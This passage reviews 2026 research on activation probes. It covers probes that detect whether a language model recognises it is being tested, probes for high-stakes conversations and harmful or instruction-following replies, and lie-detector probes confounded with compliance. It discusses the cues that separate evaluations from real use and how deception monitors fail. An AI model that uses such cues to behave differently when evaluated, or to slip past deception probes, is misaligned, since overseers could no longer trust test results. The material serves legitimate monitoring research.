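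A better experiment would have the same language model rewrite benchmark questions as casual requests, so that both labels included original and rewritten texts. It would also hold out whole sources for testing. Even then, the text itself may contain little that distinguishes a test from ordinary use. A school mathematics problem that a pupil pastes into a chatbot may match a benchmark question word for word, and no probe can tell identical texts apart. When the wording differs, the probe has to rely on whatever features usually accompany a test.

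In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) used Devbunova's four sets to test probes trained on other data. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random test gets a higher score than a random ordinary request, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. Across ten Gemma models, probes trained on a set of contrasting prompts scored between 0.63 and 0.75 at the best layer, though choosing that layer after seeing the results inflates the score. The average over all layers was only 0.46 to 0.60. If there is a general signal of being tested, these probes captured little of it.

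In another experiment, Nayan and colleagues found that a probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 after they reworded the prompts, even though the rewording badly disrupted the model's own answers. They take this as evidence of a signal that doesn't depend on format. But the reworded prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the probe could have relied on any other difference between the two halves of that collection.

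Another way to avoid separate sources is to write each task twice. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe built from 16 such pairs, in which one version reads like a user asking for help and the other like part of a test. The versions match in topic, style and length, so none of these can predict the label. But some of the test versions mention a benchmark or test, so the probe may learn to detect talk about testing and miss tests that contain none.

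### Do larger models look past the format?

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, argue that the reliance on format is mainly a weakness of small models. They gave six models both benchmark prompts and ordinary ones, and asked them to explain step by step which kind each prompt was. A larger model then sorted the explanations by their main reason. The figures are percentages of explanations, and the rest fitted none of these categories. Surface cues are the layout of the task and artificial-looking details, such as made-up names.

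| Model | All surface cues | Layout alone | Recognising a known benchmark | Reasoning about the prompt's purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 96.0 | 43.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.0 | 35.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 90.0 | 38.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.5 | 30.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0 | 33.5 | 15.0 | 17.5 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 60.0 | 28.0 | 17.5 | 19.5 |

Surface cues fall from at least 90% of the explanations in the three smallest models to 60% and 66% in the two largest, which is still a majority. Layout alone falls only from about 39% to 31% on average. Nearly half of what replaces the surface cues is recognition of a known benchmark, which is knowledge of the source rather than the context. Reasoning about the prompt's purpose accounts for less than a fifth of the explanations even in the largest models.

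Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that the explanations may also be unreliable evidence of what drives the answers. In the native-language experiments, models followed a misleading sign-off without mentioning it. A larger model might simply write more sophisticated explanations for the same decision.

Larger models showed no clear advantage on Devbunova's four sets, which offer a more direct test. When Nayan and colleagues had models judge the prompts themselves, the best AUROC was 0.622, from Gemma 3 1B. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508 on the four sets. That model and Llama 3.1 8B correctly labelled benchmark questions as tests, but they gave nearly all the rewritten chat requests the same label. On the ordinary transcripts, instruction tuning raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, while a tenfold increase in size added about 0.07.

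These experiments cover models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, which may well use context more. A better model would represent context more clearly, but a probe trained only on benchmarks and chats could still rely on layout, because layout also separates the labels in that data.

### Varying everything except the stakes

Developers who generate their own training texts can control what varies between them. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built a probe to detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. When they simply asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes examples, the model relied too much on particular words to convey the difference.

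They therefore had GPT-4o write situations in pairs that shared a field and a type of user. In one pair about teachers and students dealing with the environment, one class discovers that a chemical plant is dumping waste into the sea, and another loses interest in its compost bin. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, keeping the two messages in a pair as similar as the situations allowed. The instructions varied the tone (casual, polite, angry or vulnerable), the language (English, French, German or Hindi), the length (from about 20 to 200 words) and the type of message, which widened the range of messages. Both messages in a pair got the same instructions, so these features did not predict the label.

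The control seems to have worked for the features it covered. Probes trained on one tone, language, length or type of message did about as well on the others. But a classifier that only counts words was still 88.9% accurate on the training data. Its best clues for high stakes included "crisis" and "emergency", and its clues for low stakes included "minor" and "whiskers". "Whiskers" presumably comes from messages about pets, so some link between subject and label remained.

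A probe on Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC above 0.99 on new generated messages and about 0.916 on six outside datasets. It far outperformed a word-counting classifier on those datasets, so it had learned more than a list of alarming words. Individual words could still mislead it. It flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed "emergency".

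Adding just 32 labelled conversations from the target datasets improved the probe a lot, as a few target examples did for genre classifiers. The generated messages remained useful even with 256 real conversations.

Developers can't fully separate a question's stakes from its subject, and probably shouldn't try, because the stakes depend partly on the subject. A question about a chemical spill usually has higher stakes than one about compost. For a concept such as whether a reply is harmful, developers can control for subject by comparing replies to the same request.

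### How many kinds of conversation a probe needs

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) compares three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply is harmful, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. The test data for each concept contain several kinds of conversation. For high stakes, these are the medical records, doctor–patient dialogues, chats and software commands that McKenzie and colleagues had used.

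For the other two concepts, most of the test sets (three of the four for harmful replies and all six for instruction-following) use matched pairs, much like those in refusal training. For example, a user describes a personal dilemma, and one reply recommends the harmful course of action while the other recommends the harmless one. A probe that responds only to the subject of the request gives both replies the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

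Matched requests don't rule out shortcuts in the replies. In one of the instruction-following sets, every reply that doesn't follow the instruction is a stock refusal, so a probe can succeed by recognising refusals. A probe trained on real examples of this kind may have done so, since its AUROC was only 0.56 on the other five kinds, where replies fail in different ways, such as by contradicting a document or answering an earlier question.

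Checkervarty measured this kind of transfer for every concept by training a probe on one kind of conversation and testing it on the others. The table shows the median AUROC for texts generated by language models and for real samples from the test sources. It also shows how many generated examples a probe needed to make half of its eventual improvement, both with examples of the right kind only and with a mixture of all kinds.

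| | High stakes | Harmful reply | Instruction followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of conversation | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Transfer to other kinds, generated texts | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Transfer to other kinds, real samples | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Examples needed, right kind only | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Examples needed, mixture | 8 | 18 | 117 |

Within a single kind of text, the three concepts are about equally easy to learn, but they differ in how much training on one kind helps with another. A probe trained to detect high stakes in medical records can largely recognise them in chats, so examples of any kind are useful. For instruction-following, training on refusals teaches a probe little about contradicted documents, so most of a mixed training set adds little for any one kind.

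Checkervarty turns this into a rule for planning a dataset. If K is the number of kinds and T is the transfer score, a mixture should need about

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as a set of only the right kind. With perfect transfer (T = 1), R is 1. With none (T = 0.5), it equals K, because only one example in K is useful. For instruction-following, the real samples give 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.41 = 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. The generated texts give 3.0, although the measured median was 5.3.

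Generated texts made transfer look better than it was. When Checkervarty tested the same probes on the real test sets, transfer for high stakes fell from 0.98 to 0.80. One possible reason is that the same patterns recur in everything a language model writes, so a probe can rely on them across different kinds of text. A developer who has only generated texts should treat a high transfer score with caution.

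The results also show when to add more kinds of conversation and when to add more examples. One version of the text generators' instructions defined only the concept. The other also described each kind of conversation in the tests. For harmful replies and instruction-following, it also stated that the label never depends on topic. These figures are AUROCs averaged over four generators, calculated from the published scores.

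| | Concept only, 80 examples | Concept only, 590 examples | Kinds described, 80 examples | Kinds described, 590 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Harmful reply | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Instruction followed | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

For instruction-following, 80 examples spread over the right kinds worked as well as 590 whose kinds the generators chose freely. Adding more examples of the right kinds then raised the score from 0.71 to 0.84. For high stakes, describing the kinds helped more than adding examples, but including every kind hardly mattered, since the probe still achieved 95% of the improvement without any examples of the kind being tested. For harmful replies, neither describing the kinds nor adding examples made much difference.

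The descriptions matched the test data exactly, but most developers won't know so precisely how people will use their chatbot. Three concepts are also too few to predict which others will behave like instruction-following. But a developer can measure transfer on a small labelled set before paying for a large one.

### Lie detectors that respond to obedience

Properties other than topic and layout can also stand in for the target signal. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) examined eight earlier probe designs for detecting false or deceptive statements. In most training data for such probes, a true answer is also the more probable one, agrees with the character the model is playing, and complies with the model's instructions. They built three tests, each reversing one of these links.

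In the compliance test, for example, the instructions require an answer in square brackets, and the question is 7 + 6. The true answer appears as "(13)" and the false one as "[11]". A probe that responds to compliance will give the false answer a higher truth score.

On Llama 3.3 70B, every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. All but one had an AUROC below 0.4 on the compliance test, so they usually ranked false statements that complied with instructions above true statements that did not. The exception scored 0.956 on that test but 0 on the test that reversed the link with the character's beliefs.

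The remedy was again to break the link in the training data. Von Klinski and colleagues took simple true and false statements from earlier work and added questions such as whether oxygen has the symbol O, with an instruction to answer "No" whatever the question. They included both answers and labelled "Yes" as the truthful one. Adding such examples raised the AUROC on the compliance test from 0.105 to 1.000, as expected, since they target the same link. A more telling test used answers from characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, with true and false answers placed after the same description of the character. The AUROC on this test rose from 0.885 to 0.976, although none of the training examples involved such characters.

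A probe can pass all three tests and still be an unreliable lie detector. On Gemma 4 31B, one of the earlier probes scored at least 0.99 on all three but 0.171 on the answers from flat-earthers and similar characters. Another confound, which the researchers had not identified, was probably still affecting its scores.
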